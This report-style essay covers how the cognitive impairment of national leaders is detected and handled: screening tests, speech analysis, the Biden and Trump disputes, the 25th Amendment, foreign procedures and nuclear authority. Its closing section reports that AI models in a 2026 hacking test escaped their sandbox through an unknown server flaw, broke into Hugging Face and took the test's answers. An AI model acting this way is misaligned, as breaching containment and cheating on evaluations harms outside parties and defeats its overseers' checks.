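Legislators meet the leader occasionally, often in large groups. The leader's own party can punish members who speak up, and the public discounts what opponents say. Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman, ran against President Joe Biden for the party's nomination from October 2023, arguing in part that voters thought Biden was too old. He lost badly and left Congress. On 2 July 2024, five days after Biden's disastrous debate, Lloyd Doggett became the first sitting Democrat in Congress to call publicly for Biden to withdraw. Many of his colleagues were already saying the same thing in private.

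Foreign governments can watch a leader at summits and collect intelligence on him, but they rarely gain by publishing what they learn, because doing so could reveal a source or damage relations. They also often fail to see how ill a leader is. CIA analysts underestimated Brezhnev's illness in 1975. French doctors diagnosed the Shah of Iran, a close American ally, with a cancer of the blood and lymph system in 1974, but by most accounts officials in Washington learned of it only in 1979, after he had lost power.

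### What a ten-minute test can detect

A screening test would reduce reliance on these people if it could show whether a leader's judgment was sound. The White House uses the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which takes about ten minutes and covers memory, attention, language, orientation, executive function and spatial skills. It is scored out of 30, and doctors generally treat 26 or more as normal (IBTimes UK, *Trump's 'Perfect' Cognitive Test Isn't What It Seems*).

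Only four of the 30 points on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment depend on executive function. One is for a short version of the Trail Making Test, one is for listing words that begin with a given letter, and two are for saying what pairs of things have in common. Someone who lost all four and got everything else right would score 26, which is normal. The test doesn't include choosing between two bad options, listening to an objection or abandoning a plan that has failed. A high score is therefore good evidence against moderate dementia, but little evidence of sound judgment in a crisis.

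Even for the abilities it does measure, a screening test makes errors, and how much they matter depends on how common impairment is. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people the test flags, and specificity is the share of unimpaired people it clears. Assume that 5% of leaders are impaired, that sensitivity is 80% and that specificity is 90%. Among 1,000 leaders, the results would be:

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
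| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test flags them | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Test clears them | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged leaders are impaired:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30, or about 30%.

If 5% of leaders are impaired, a test that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will produce about 70% false alarms among its positive results, because the unimpaired group is so much larger. If 15% are impaired, which may be closer to the truth for leaders over 70, about 59% of the positive results would be true. At the 5% rate, a normal result lowers a leader's chance of impairment to about 1%, but only for the kinds of impairment the test can detect.

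Gong and colleagues think cognitive assessments would be especially useful for candidates. A false alarm could badly harm a candidate in the last weeks of a campaign, so a candidate who screens positive should have a full examination before anyone publishes the result.

### What public speech can show

Researchers who can't examine a leader can still analyse recordings of him. *Tracking Discourse Complexity Preceding Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Berisha, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compared Reagan's answers at press conferences with those of his successor, George H. W. Bush, who had no known diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Over time Reagan, but not Bush, used fewer different words, more fillers such as "um", and more vague nouns such as "something".

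The correlation between time and Reagan's use of fillers and vague nouns was 0.36, so time accounted for about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation between press conferences. Labroots (2015), drawing on a press report, notes that Reagan may also have simplified his speech on purpose, or still have felt the effects of the 1981 attempt on his life and the anaesthesia that followed. The researchers' own university stressed in *Reagan speech helps ASU researchers unlock possible early signs of Alzheimer's* (ASU News) that the findings do not prove his judgment was affected.

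Beckmann (2024) found a simpler explanation for the fall in the number of different words Reagan used. Reporters had begun to ask him more follow-up questions, and a president who is still on the same subject will repeat himself. With the number and type of questions held constant, Reagan's rate of unique words stayed steady for all eight years. This removes the most striking part of the 2015 result but leaves its findings on fillers and vague nouns. *The Reagan Diaries Reconsidered*, a review article, describes shorter entries, thinner analysis and trouble finding words in the second-term entries of *The Reagan Diaries*, and suggests early dementia. But a busy or bored diarist also writes less, and the reviewer knew that Reagan was later diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

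Scripts make the analysis much harder because the speechwriter chose the words. Coutanche and Paulus therefore removed prepared statements in *An Empirical Analysis of Popular Press Claims Regarding Linguistic Change* (2018), which repeated the Reagan analysis on Trump. They used the first 1,000 words he spoke in each of 48 Fox News interviews from 2011 to 2017. His fillers and vague nouns increased about as much as Reagan's had, and the rise began before he announced his candidacy in 2015, so the strain of office can't have started it. The number of different words he used didn't change. Coutanche and Paulus warn that nobody has validated these counts as measures of mental ability. The fillers they counted also include "so", "actually" and "literally", which can become more common across a whole population as speech fashions change.

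Journalists' analyses often use speeches, where scripts are a bigger problem. Dolan (2025), in *Trump shows signs of cognitive shift after 2024 shooting, study suggests*, described a computer analysis of metaphors in Trump's campaign speeches. It found that he returned to patterns from 2016 after the attempt on his life. His speechwriters could have produced the same change by reusing the message that won in 2016.

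Other comparisons have conflicting results. The psychologist James Pennebaker found that Trump was using simpler words and sentences than before his election, The New Republic reported. But a newspaper analysis found that the complexity of his speech had stayed relatively steady, according to the New York Times article *Donald Trump’s speeches, increasingly angry and rambling, reignite the question of age*. The article also cited a 2022 study that found both Trump and Biden used simpler language than the average president. Pennebaker found that both men were using more all-or-nothing words such as "always" and "never", which he linked to cognitive decline. Politicians may also use simple language because their audiences like it.

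Detectors built since then are more accurate, but they have mostly been tested on patients doing set tasks. *Forgotten Words* (2026) cites a review of 51 studies in which programs that used only text identified dementia with an average accuracy of 83%. In most of this research, English speakers describe a standard drawing of children stealing biscuits in a kitchen. If a program correctly classified 83% of impaired leaders and 83% of unimpaired ones, and 5% of leaders were impaired, only about one in five of the leaders it flagged would be impaired.

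Some of the test sets are small. *Integrating acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer’s detection* used 108 recordings to train its model and 48 to test it, so one mistake changes the accuracy by about two percentage points, though the researchers also tried the model on a separate collection. *CognoSpeak* (2025) used a virtual agent to ask people memory questions and give them standard tests. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who have the condition with the share of people with the condition who are flagged, was 0.873. A head of government is unlikely to take such a test and publish the result.

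When a leader reads from a script, the sound of his voice may reveal more than his words. In a study summarised by ADA News, pitch, timing and variability best predicted cognitive impairment, and the researchers reproduced the result in a second group. Following one person over time is better than comparing him with strangers, because it allows for his usual style. *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment* (2025) describes tracking a patient this way as particularly valuable. For a politician, that would take years of unscripted recordings made under similar conditions. His staff control how many of these recordings are made, and they can cancel an interview on a bad day.

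### Joe Biden

Biden was 78 when he took office in 2021 and 82 when he left. According to the University of Otago, his aides tried to mask his failing capacities by cutting back press conferences, media appearances and meetings with members of Congress. The motive is harder to establish than the cuts, because Biden had been prone to gaffes for decades and a cautious staff might have limited any such president's public appearances in an election year.

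In February 2024 President Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, declared him fit for duty after a physical that included a neurological examination but no cognitive test. That month Robert Hur, the special counsel investigating Biden's handling of classified documents, wrote that one reason he was not bringing charges was that a jury would probably see Biden as a well-meaning elderly man with a poor memory. Biden angrily replied that his memory was fine. On 4 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that people who had met Biden privately had seen signs of decline. The White House dismissed the article as partisan, and many of the sources critical of Biden were Republicans.

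On 27 June 2024 more than 50 million people watched Biden debate Trump. He spoke hoarsely, lost his train of thought and at times failed to finish an answer. His team blamed a cold, and Biden later blamed foreign travel as well. He withdrew from the election on 21 July and served out his term. The debate showed that he was badly impaired for 90 minutes that evening, but not why, or how often he had been in that state before.

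Two journalists, Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson, argued in a May 2025 book that Biden's family and closest aides had hidden a serious decline. Most of the people they interviewed were Democrats, who had less reason than Republicans to invent it but had just lost an election and were looking for someone to blame. Biden denied that month that he had declined cognitively in his last year in office. In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that aides had concealed his condition and had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, for decisions without proof that he had approved them. Democrats on the committee answered that the former officials who testified had said Biden made his own decisions, and Biden said the same. His physician, Kevin O'Connor, refused to answer the committee's questions, citing patient confidentiality and his constitutional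 right not to incriminate himself, so his refusal is not evidence either way.

Nobody has published a diagnosis of a cognitive disorder in Biden. Aides, donors and members of Congress described good days and bad ones, so people who met him at different times could honestly disagree about his condition.

### Donald Trump

On 30 April 2026 two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Jack Reed, had a statement on Trump's fitness printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Its 36 signatories include 29 medical doctors, mostly psychiatrists, and the rest are mainly psychologists. The signatories described disorganised speech, factual confusion, apparent sleepiness in public, grandiose beliefs and poor impulse control, and concluded that he was "mentally unfit" and should leave office. They acknowledged that none of them had examined him and said that a formal diagnosis was not their role.

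The signatories avoided naming a disorder, which is the riskiest kind of judgment to make from a distance. But the Goldwater rule is not limited to diagnoses, so it arguably covers their opinion too. Some of their evidence, such as sleepiness in meetings, is visible on film, though film does not show the cause. Other items, such as threats against opponents and sudden changes in policy, are political conduct that a healthy leader might choose. Many of these habits are also old. The New York Times reported that John Kelly, Trump's chief of staff in his first term, was so convinced Trump was unbalanced that he bought a book by mental health professionals to understand him. Those earlier concerns weaken the case for a recent decline, though the signatories argue that Trump has become worse since 2024.

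Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had already written to Barbabella on 10 April to request a comprehensive cognitive assessment and a briefing for Congress. He cited earlier criticism of Biden's acuity to show that both parties considered the matter a public concern, though each party has been much more willing to see decline in the other's president than in its own.

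The White House spokesman, Davis Ingle, accused the doctors of "armchair diagnosis" for political purposes and called Trump the sharpest president in American history. On 26 May, Trump spent three hours at Walter Reed, a military hospital. Three days later, Barbabella reported in a memo that 22 specialists had carried out assessments including heart scans and cancer screening. Trump had scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal test, and the memo recorded normal mental status, strength, reflexes, gait and balance. According to ABC News' *Trump’s physician says the president is in 'excellent health'* (2026), Barbabella found him "fully fit" to serve.

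Trump called his perfect score on the cognitive test proof of "extreme intelligence" and wanted future candidates to take the test. Salon's *Trump says cognitive test proves “extreme intelligence,” doctors disagree* (2026) notes that it screens for impairment and doesn't measure intelligence. He had taken it several times before, and people can improve with practice, though the test has alternative versions. Still, a perfect score from a man of 79 is evidence against the more obvious kinds of dementia, and the doctors who signed the statement had no test results at all. The score is much weaker evidence about impulse control, one of their main concerns.

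Some people have questioned whether the medical reports are complete. Trump said in October 2025 that he had had an MRI scan, and for months the White House did not explain why. In January 2026 he and Barbabella said it had been a CT scan to rule out heart trouble, according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Demand Public Cognitive Test for 'Incoherent' Trump, 79* (2026). The cardiologist Jonathan Reiner asked why Trump needed another such scan in May, since doctors don't usually repeat one within months unless an earlier finding worries them, as News Ghana's *Doctor Declares Trump Fit After Walter Reed Physical* reported. The confusion over the first scan gives people less reason to trust the medical reports, though neither matter is evidence of a cognitive problem.

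The dispute had changed little by the end of November 2026. After a rally on 1 November, Henry David Abraham, one of the signatories, said that Trump's behaviour was consistent with "evolving dementia" but might also reflect a mood disorder, according to IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Claims Donald Trump Exhibits Signs of Evolving Dementia and Psychiatric Illness* (2026). Trump told the same rally that his digressions were a technique he calls "the weave", telling related stories before returning to his point. Later that month, social media users speculated from his posture that he had had a stroke. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Unsteady Appearance Fuels Stroke Speculation Among X Users* (2026) found no released medical evidence of one, and the May memo was still the latest detailed report.

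### Who spoke first, and how long it took

Historians can date the onset of five leaders' illnesses closely enough to measure how long it took a doctor to describe them in public.

| Leader | Onset or diagnosis | First detailed public account by a doctor who treated him | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woodrow Wilson | Stroke, October 1919 | Hugh Young, February 1920 | 4 months |
| Winston Churchill | Stroke, June 1953 | Lord Moran, 1966 | About 13 years |
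| Mao Zedong | Motor neuron disease, 1974 | Li Zhisui, 1994 | 20 years |
| Leonid Brezhnev | Collapse, November 1974 | Yevgeny Chazov, 1992 | About 17 years |
| François Mitterrand | Cancer, November 1981 | Claude Gubler, January 1996 | 14 years |

Four of the five doctors spoke publicly only after the patient had died. Young, the exception, told a newspaper that Wilson had had a clot in the brain, but insisted that his mind was unimpaired. These are only the cases that came to light, so doctors who never spoke are missing.

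Outsiders were faster to report a leader's illness, but less accurate. Senator George Moses wrote of Wilson's brain lesion within about two weeks of the stroke, but put the paralysis on the wrong side. Foreign radio stations were carrying rumours about Brezhnev within three months of his collapse. Churchill's ministers and newspaper owners kept his paralysis secret well enough that he confirmed it himself, in the House of Commons in March 1955.

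There is no agreed date for when Reagan or Biden began to decline, and no agreement that Trump has declined. The press was questioning Reagan's age within two days of the 1984 debate, ten years before his diagnosis and more than two years before Cannon's advice to Baker. Most voters were telling pollsters in 2023 that Biden was too old for a second term, months before Hur's report and nearly a year before Democrats in Congress said so openly. The voters were judging his age and what they saw on television, so they could have been right without knowing anything about his health. Barbabella examined Trump, O'Connor examined Biden, and both doctors declared their patients fit. Their opinions deserve more weight than a stranger's, but less than a doctor's word usually gets, since Gubler also signed reassuring bulletins while Mitterrand had cancer.

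## Transferring power and limiting what one leader can order alone

Even after someone reports that a leader is ill, officials need a lawful way to transfer his powers. Woodrow Wilson's cabinet lacked one in 1919, but the 25th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution has provided one since 1967. Section 3 lets a president transfer his powers temporarily, and Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not do so.

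### Section 3: a president who agrees

Under Section 3 of the 25th Amendment, the president can make the vice president acting president by writing to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the majority party's longest-serving senator) that he is unable to do his job. He takes his powers back by writing to them again. Neither letter needs anyone's approval.

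The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) lists four times a president transferred power under the amendment, each to cover a period under anaesthesia. Ronald Reagan had cancer surgery in 1985, and George W. Bush (2002 and 2007) and Joe Biden (2021) had routine procedures. Reagan's use was informal, since he wrote in his letter that he doubted the amendment was meant for such short absences. His transfer lasted about eight hours and Biden's lasted 85 minutes.

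Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment works well for planned surgery because the president knows in advance that he will be unconscious. It does not help when a president no longer recognizes his own impairment, because he has to declare the inability himself.

### Section 4: a president who does not

Under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet, meaning at least eight of the 15 heads of executive departments, must agree that the president is unable to serve. The vice president becomes acting president as soon as they send Congress a letter saying so.

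| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare the president unable to serve | Vice president and at least 8 of 15 department heads | None |
| Reply that no inability exists | President | None, and he can repeat it |
| Contest the reply | Vice president and at least 8 department heads | 4 days |
| Assemble, if not in session | Congress | 48 hours |
| Decide | Two-thirds of those voting in each house | 21 days |

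The president gets his powers back if the vice president and cabinet miss the four-day deadline, if either house falls short of two-thirds, or if Congress lets the 21 days run out. The vice president stays in charge while Congress decides. The wording is less clear about the four days before that, though most scholars think he stays in charge then too. A contested case could last 27 days. Just Security's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment Today* warns that even many trained lawyers misread the procedure.

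The National Constitution Center points out that the voting rule favours the president. If every member votes, the vice president needs 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to restore the president. Removal by impeachment needs the same two-thirds in the Senate but only a simple majority in the House. Section 4 also leaves the president in office without his powers, and he can demand them back as often as he likes.

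Nobody has ever used Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. It could not have been used on the night of the October 1973 alert, even if Richard Nixon had been incapacitated, because the vice presidency was vacant. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) lists a vacant vice presidency among several gaps, along with a president and vice president who are both disabled. Some scholars want Congress to let the next official in the line of succession act when there is no vice president able to serve.

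### Why nobody used it in 1981

On 30 March 1981 John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel. The bullet stopped close to Reagan's heart, and surgeons operated for hours under general anaesthesia. The 25th Amendment was designed for this kind of emergency. Reagan was conscious when he reached the hospital and could have signed a Section 3 letter, but nobody asked him to.

Vice President George H. W. Bush was on a plane over Texas without a secure telephone line. In the White House Situation Room, the president's lawyer, Fred Fielding, had papers ready for a transfer of power. Richard Darman, another aide, thought the cabinet should not be discussing them and locked them in his safe. Reagan's senior advisers at the hospital had also decided against a transfer, because they expected him to wake up within hours and did not want to alarm the public or make a president ten weeks into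 office look weak.

Meanwhile Alexander Haig, Nixon's former chief of staff and now secretary of state, told reporters that he was "in control here" until Bush returned, although the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore were ahead of him in the line of succession. Haig also quarrelled with the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had raised the readiness of some bomber crews. For several hours the president was unconscious but still legally in office, and Bush had not taken over.

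The next morning Reagan signed a bill on dairy prices from his hospital bed, which his staff offered as proof that he was governing. Signing a bill is weak evidence that a patient on painkillers can weigh a decision. His physician, Daniel Ruge, later said that not using the 25th Amendment had been a mistake. A short transfer would have had few drawbacks, because Reagan could have reclaimed his powers with a letter and nobody would have had reason to contest it.

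### Comas and slow declines

If a president is in a coma, the vice president and cabinet can all see the problem and the president cannot dispute it. Under the 25th Amendment, Congress receives a letter but does not need to vote. Each step is harder in a slow decline. The vice president has to accuse the person who chose him, and he looks ambitious because he would gain power. The department heads also owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss them if he learns of the plan before they sign. If they do sign, the president will insist that he is well, perhaps sincerely. Congress then has up to three weeks to decide, and one good speech in that time could persuade it that he is fit.

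The word "unable" in the Twenty-fifth Amendment makes it harder to transfer power from a president in cognitive decline. The drafters left it undefined on purpose, so that later officials could deal with situations they had not foreseen. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had both physical and mental inability in mind, but a commentator it quotes concludes that they did not mean to include "unpopularity, incompetence, impeachable conduct, poor judgment, [or] laziness". That exclusion is sensible, since otherwise a cabinet could overturn an election because it disliked a policy. But the loss of executive function mostly appears as poor judgment, so a president who can no longer change course when a plan fails will look stubborn to anyone who has not tested him.

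Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment would probably not have removed Wilson from power even if it had existed in 1919. Vice President Marshall did not want the job, and Wilson's doctor would not sign a statement of disability. If they had acted anyway, Wilson could have sent a letter from his bed declaring himself fit. To regain his powers, he would then have needed the support of more than a third of one house of Congress, and a visit like the one on 5 December, when he joked with two senators, would probably have won it.

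### Raskin's commission

The vice president can also act with a majority of "such other body as Congress may by law provide" instead of the cabinet, but Congress has never created such a body (Murrill, *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5*). Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, first proposed one in 2020, according to a Reuters report published by Arab News (*US Democratic lawmaker Raskin seeks commission to oversee removal of presidents*, 2026). Raskin, who has asked Donald Trump's physician for a cognitive assessment, introduced a new bill on 14 April 2026.

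*Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a draft that would create a 17-member commission. The party leaders in each chamber would choose eight doctors, four of them psychiatrists, and eight former senior officials, such as presidents and secretaries of state, four for each party. These 16 would elect a chair. Serving politicians, federal employees and members of the armed forces could not join, so no commissioner would be examining their own commander-in-chief.

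The commission could examine a president only after both houses passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, so he could not veto it. Because the bill uses fast-track rules from a 1990 law on closing military bases, which limit debate, a Senate minority could not filibuster the resolution. The commission would have 72 hours to examine the president and another 72 to report. If he refused the examination, the commissioners would take his refusal into account. Refusal is weak evidence of illness, since a healthy president might refuse on principle, but without some such rule he could refuse without consequence.

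*Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, from the Office of Rep. Jamie Raskin, argues that Congress should have created the commission in 1967. The case for it is strongest when a president has threatened to dismiss his cabinet, because he could not dismiss the commissioners. Doctors could also give a vice president some protection against accusations of staging a coup.

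Critics of such a body have several objections, most of them older than this bill:

- Officials outside the executive branch would be judging the president, which may violate the separation of powers. But the amendment itself allows Congress to choose the body, and Congress already has the last word in a contested case, so this objection seems weaker than the others.
- The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024 that a new body would displace the cabinet. Raskin's office says the vice president could use either. If the two bodies disagreed during a crisis, generals might not know whose orders were lawful.
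- Apart from illness, alcohol and drugs, the bill covers "any other condition or contingency" that leaves a president unable to serve, which critics could read as a way to bring poor judgment back in.
- A party could boycott it. If leaders failed to make their appointments, the commission would consist of whoever had been appointed, and one side might then have chosen every member.

Opponents could also point to the bill's politics. According to Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026), more than 85 Democrats in Congress had called the week before for Trump's impeachment or removal under the amendment, after he threatened Iran. Hindustan Times' *Is Trump fit to lead* reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, also called for its use. They were responding to a threat rather than a medical event, and the White House rejected the claims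 about his health. The Office of Rep. Luz Rivas' *Congresswoman Luz Rivas Co-Sponsors Bill to Hold Trump Accountable* (2026) counted 64 House Democrats backing the bill alongside Raskin and named no Republicans.

Even a commission could not transfer power without the vice president's agreement. The bill calls for him to record any disagreement in the commission's report, but Vice President JD Vance could have stopped the process by refusing to sign.

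### The proposal after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Late that November, The Daily Beast's *Cognitive Doctor Urges Vance to Pull 25th Amendment Trigger* reported that Raskin wanted the new Congress to revive the commission. The doctor in the headline is Vincent Greenwood, a psychologist who had scored Trump on a psychopathy checklist without examining him. Galenti (2026) wrote in a partisan newsletter article, *Clinical psychologist begs JD Vance to invoke the 25th Amendment against Trump*, that Democrats were preparing "a legislative tool", but named only the bill Raskin had already introduced. That bill lapses when the old Congress ends, so Raskin would have to reintroduce it.

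It was not among the party's top priorities. Healthcare and the Iran war came first, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). The Irish Times' *Democrats pledge to expose ‘absolute avalanche of corruption’ under Donald Trump* (2026) reported that Raskin, who expected to chair the House Judiciary Committee, told reporters his "overriding priority" was restoring the rule of law and that a third impeachment could distract from corruption inquiries.

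The larger obstacle is the number of votes needed. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, the same share that a contested Section 4 case requires. A month after the election, *Elections Have Consequences*, a newsletter article on the party's plans, reported 259 Democratic seats in the House with three races undecided. Even if Democrats won all three, they would be 28 votes short of the 290 needed for an override. Committee hearings on a president's health are more likely because they don't need his signature, but a physician can decline to answer questions, as Biden's doctor did.

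### France, Russia, Britain and China

Other states have divided the same decision differently, and some have left it out.

| Country | Who decides that the leader is incapacitated | Who takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France (constitution, Article 7) | Constitutional Council, by absolute majority, if the government asks | President of the Senate |
| Russia (constitution, Article 92) | Not specified | Prime minister |
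| Britain | No rule; in practice the cabinet, the party or the House of Commons | Whoever can command a majority in the Commons |
| China | No public procedure | For a vacant state presidency, the vice president; for the party leadership, whomever the Central Committee elects |

In France, the Constitutional Council, a court-like body, decides whether a president is incapacitated, rather than the people who would inherit the job. If it declares the incapacity permanent, voters elect a new president within weeks. An acting president cannot call a referendum or dissolve the National Assembly, so he has less to gain from the decision. But the Council can act only if the government asks, and the government has to know that something is wrong. In late 1994, when Claude Gubler thought François Mitterrand could no longer work, Prime Minister Édouard Balladur was preparing to run for president himself,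 so a request from him would have looked like a political manoeuvre.

Russia's constitution lists "persistent inability for health reasons" among the grounds for ending a president's term early, followed by an election within three months. It doesn't specify who decides whether a president is unable to serve, so the provision works mainly when the president cooperates. Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack between the two rounds of the 1996 election and hid it from voters. That November he signed his powers over to his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, before a heart bypass operation and took them back within a day.

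A British prime minister has no fixed personal term, and colleagues can replace one for any reason, without a medical finding. They can therefore remove an ill leader quickly, but they can remove a healthy, unpopular one just as quickly. The system works against an ill leader only if colleagues know about the illness and are willing to act, and Winston Churchill's ministers in 1953 were not. Cover for short absences is improvised. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, he asked the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, to deputise, and ministers would not say who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

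China's constitution sets out what happens if the presidency becomes vacant, but that office matters much less than the leadership of the party and of its military commission. The party's charter has the Central Committee elect the general secretary but contains no procedure for declaring one unfit. If the general secretary had a stroke, the outcome would presumably depend on the few people who controlled access to him, as it did under Mao.

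### Tunisia, November 1987

Habib Bourguiba had led Tunisia since independence and had been president for life since 1975. Under Article 57 of the constitution, the prime minister would take over if the president died, resigned or became absolutely incapacitated, but no one was responsible for deciding whether he was incapacitated. In October 1987 Bourguiba appointed Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, a general who had run the security services, as prime minister.

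On the night of 6 November Ben Ali assembled seven doctors to sign a certificate that Bourguiba could no longer carry out his duties. By later accounts, some of them had not examined him recently. The next morning Ben Ali announced on the radio that he was president. Bourguiba, who was 84, was confined until his death in 2000.

The certificate declaring Bourguiba unfit for office may well have been true. People who worked with him described memory lapses and appointments that he made and then reversed, and many Tunisians welcomed the change. The procedure made it a coup, because Ben Ali, who would inherit the office, chose the doctors, they signed overnight, and Bourguiba had no chance to answer and no parliament or court to appeal to. No election followed until 1989, when Ben Ali stood unopposed. He abolished the presidency for life, later had the limit on his own terms removed, and ruled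 until an uprising drove him out in 2011.

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is slow and hard to complete partly to prevent a takeover like Ben Ali's. The American vice president also gains power when the president is declared unfit, but the president can dispute the declaration the same day, and two-thirds of both houses of Congress must then vote against him to keep him from resuming his powers. The safeguards that would have stopped Ben Ali also make it harder to remove a president from power when he really is impaired.

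### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

Any procedure for transferring power takes hours at best, and a nuclear decision may have to be made in minutes. A US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so nobody else has to consent. A military aide stays near him with a case of strike options and communications equipment. He would normally consult military commanders and advisers, but he does not have to follow their advice. He proves his identity with a code from a card he carries, and officers at the Pentagon or another command post then send the order to the crews. Land-based missiles could launch within minutes.

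General Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that officers must refuse an illegal order. This duty protects against a strike with no conceivable justification, but much less against an impaired president, whose order can be lawful even if it results from a drug, a sleepless night or a failure to understand a warning.

The legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts suggested that the defence secretary should certify that a president's order to use nuclear weapons is genuine, and the attorney general that it is legal. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have instead proposed that a president should need a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first.

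The main cost of a second signature is speed. Suppose, for illustration, that any official can be reached in time 95% of the time. If the president and one named official must both approve, the chance of reaching both is

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

An enemy might hope to exploit that gap. But if any one of three officials could sign, the figure would return to almost 95%, because all three are very unlikely to be unreachable at once. The drawback almost disappears if the rule applies only to first use, when no missiles are on their way and the president can wait an hour.

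Some lawyers think Congress cannot require a second signature on a president's order, because the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief and a subordinate would then have a veto over him. Supporters answer that Congress has the power to declare war and to make rules for the armed forces. A second signature works only if the signer is independent. A president can dismiss his defence secretary, as Nixon forced out the officials who would not dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. He cannot dismiss the vice president, who is elected, but he can leave the vice president out of briefings.

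### Schlesinger's instructions, 1974

James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defence secretary, reportedly set up such a check without any law. As Nixon's presidency collapsed in the summer of 1974, he told military commanders to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, according to newspaper reports published within weeks of Nixon's resignation on 9 August. Schlesinger later confirmed the outline.

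No written order has come to light. Accounts differ on whether he meant nuclear weapons or any movement of troops, since he also worried that someone might use soldiers to keep Nixon in power. They also differ on how far the instruction went below the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

Its legality depends on what he intended. By law, military orders ran from the president through the defence secretary, so asking to see them first could count as insisting on the proper channel. If he intended to block a valid order from Nixon, he was taking a power that nobody had given him. The country may have been safer for it, but the arrangement rested on one official's private judgment, and the public could not know about it or object. A defence secretary who was himself reckless, or wrong about the president, could have done the same.

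### Limits that apply to every leader

Term and age limits can remove a leader without a medical diagnosis or an accusation of unfitness, but they don't help when a leader falls ill before reaching the limit. An age limit of 75 would have removed Churchill before his 1953 stroke at 78, and Mao before doctors diagnosed his motor neuron disease at 80. It would not have removed Wilson, Mitterrand or Brezhnev, who became ill at 62, 65 and 67. An eight-year term limit would have removed Brezhnev and Mao before they became ill, but not Wilson, who had his stroke in his seventh year in office.

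Both limits also take a choice away from voters, who may prefer an experienced leader of 80 to the alternative. In the United States, a maximum age for presidents would need a constitutional amendment. North Dakota voters approved an age limit for their members of Congress in 2024, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 1995 that states cannot add qualifications for serving in Congress.

Required medical reports leave the choice with voters, but they reduce the leader's privacy and depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. Mitterrand's bulletins were worse than publishing nothing because they falsely reassured people. An independent panel would be more credible, particularly if it tested executive function every year and compared the results, though it would still raise some false alarms. In July 2026, after several long unexplained absences, The New Republic's *We Need a Congressional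 Injury Report* called for legislators to disclose their health too. These legislators would have to judge a president's fitness in a contested Section 4 case.

Lowering the alert level of nuclear forces would limit an impaired leader by giving other people time to intervene. The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. If crews needed a day to prepare them, for instance because the warheads were stored separately, advisers could argue against a launch, a vice president could collect signatures to transfer power, and a president who had been drinking could sober up. A president could order this change without new legislation. But missiles that cannot launch quickly are easier to destroy on the ground, and in a crisis each side might rush to make its forces ready before the other. Submarines at sea reduce the first danger because they are hard to find,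 but the president could still order a quick launch from them unless their missiles also took longer to prepare.

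## Decisions about AI that reach a head of government

Nobody has documented a case in which an impaired head of government mishandled a decision about artificial intelligence. How illness would affect such a decision must be inferred from older cases, such as those of Wilson, Mao and Brezhnev. Nuclear launch orders are also an imperfect comparison, because heads of government had days or months to make the AI decisions that reached them in 2026, and other people could have made several of those decisions.

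| Decision | Time available | Technical knowledge needed | How easily undone | Who could act without the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responding when an AI system breaks into outside computers | Hours to contain it, weeks to decide on penalties | High to contain it, low for penalties | Easily, except for retaliation against the wrong party | The company, the victim's security staff, government agencies |
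| Allowing or halting a model or its development | Days to months | High | A halt easily; a release hardly at all once copies spread | A cabinet officer, the company |
| Agreeing limits with a rival state | Months to years | Moderate, mainly about what each side can check | Either side can withdraw, at a cost in trust | Ministers can negotiate, but only the leader can commit |
| Choosing who oversees the companies | Months | Low to moderate | Easily at first, harder once companies and officials have adapted | The legislature, and partly the companies |

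The entries are judgments from how events unfolded in 2026, and a faster crisis could shorten any of the times.

### When an AI system breaks into outside computers

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI models could hack. It had weakened the safeguards that normally make them refuse. The test computers had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a server on OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the test's answers from its database.

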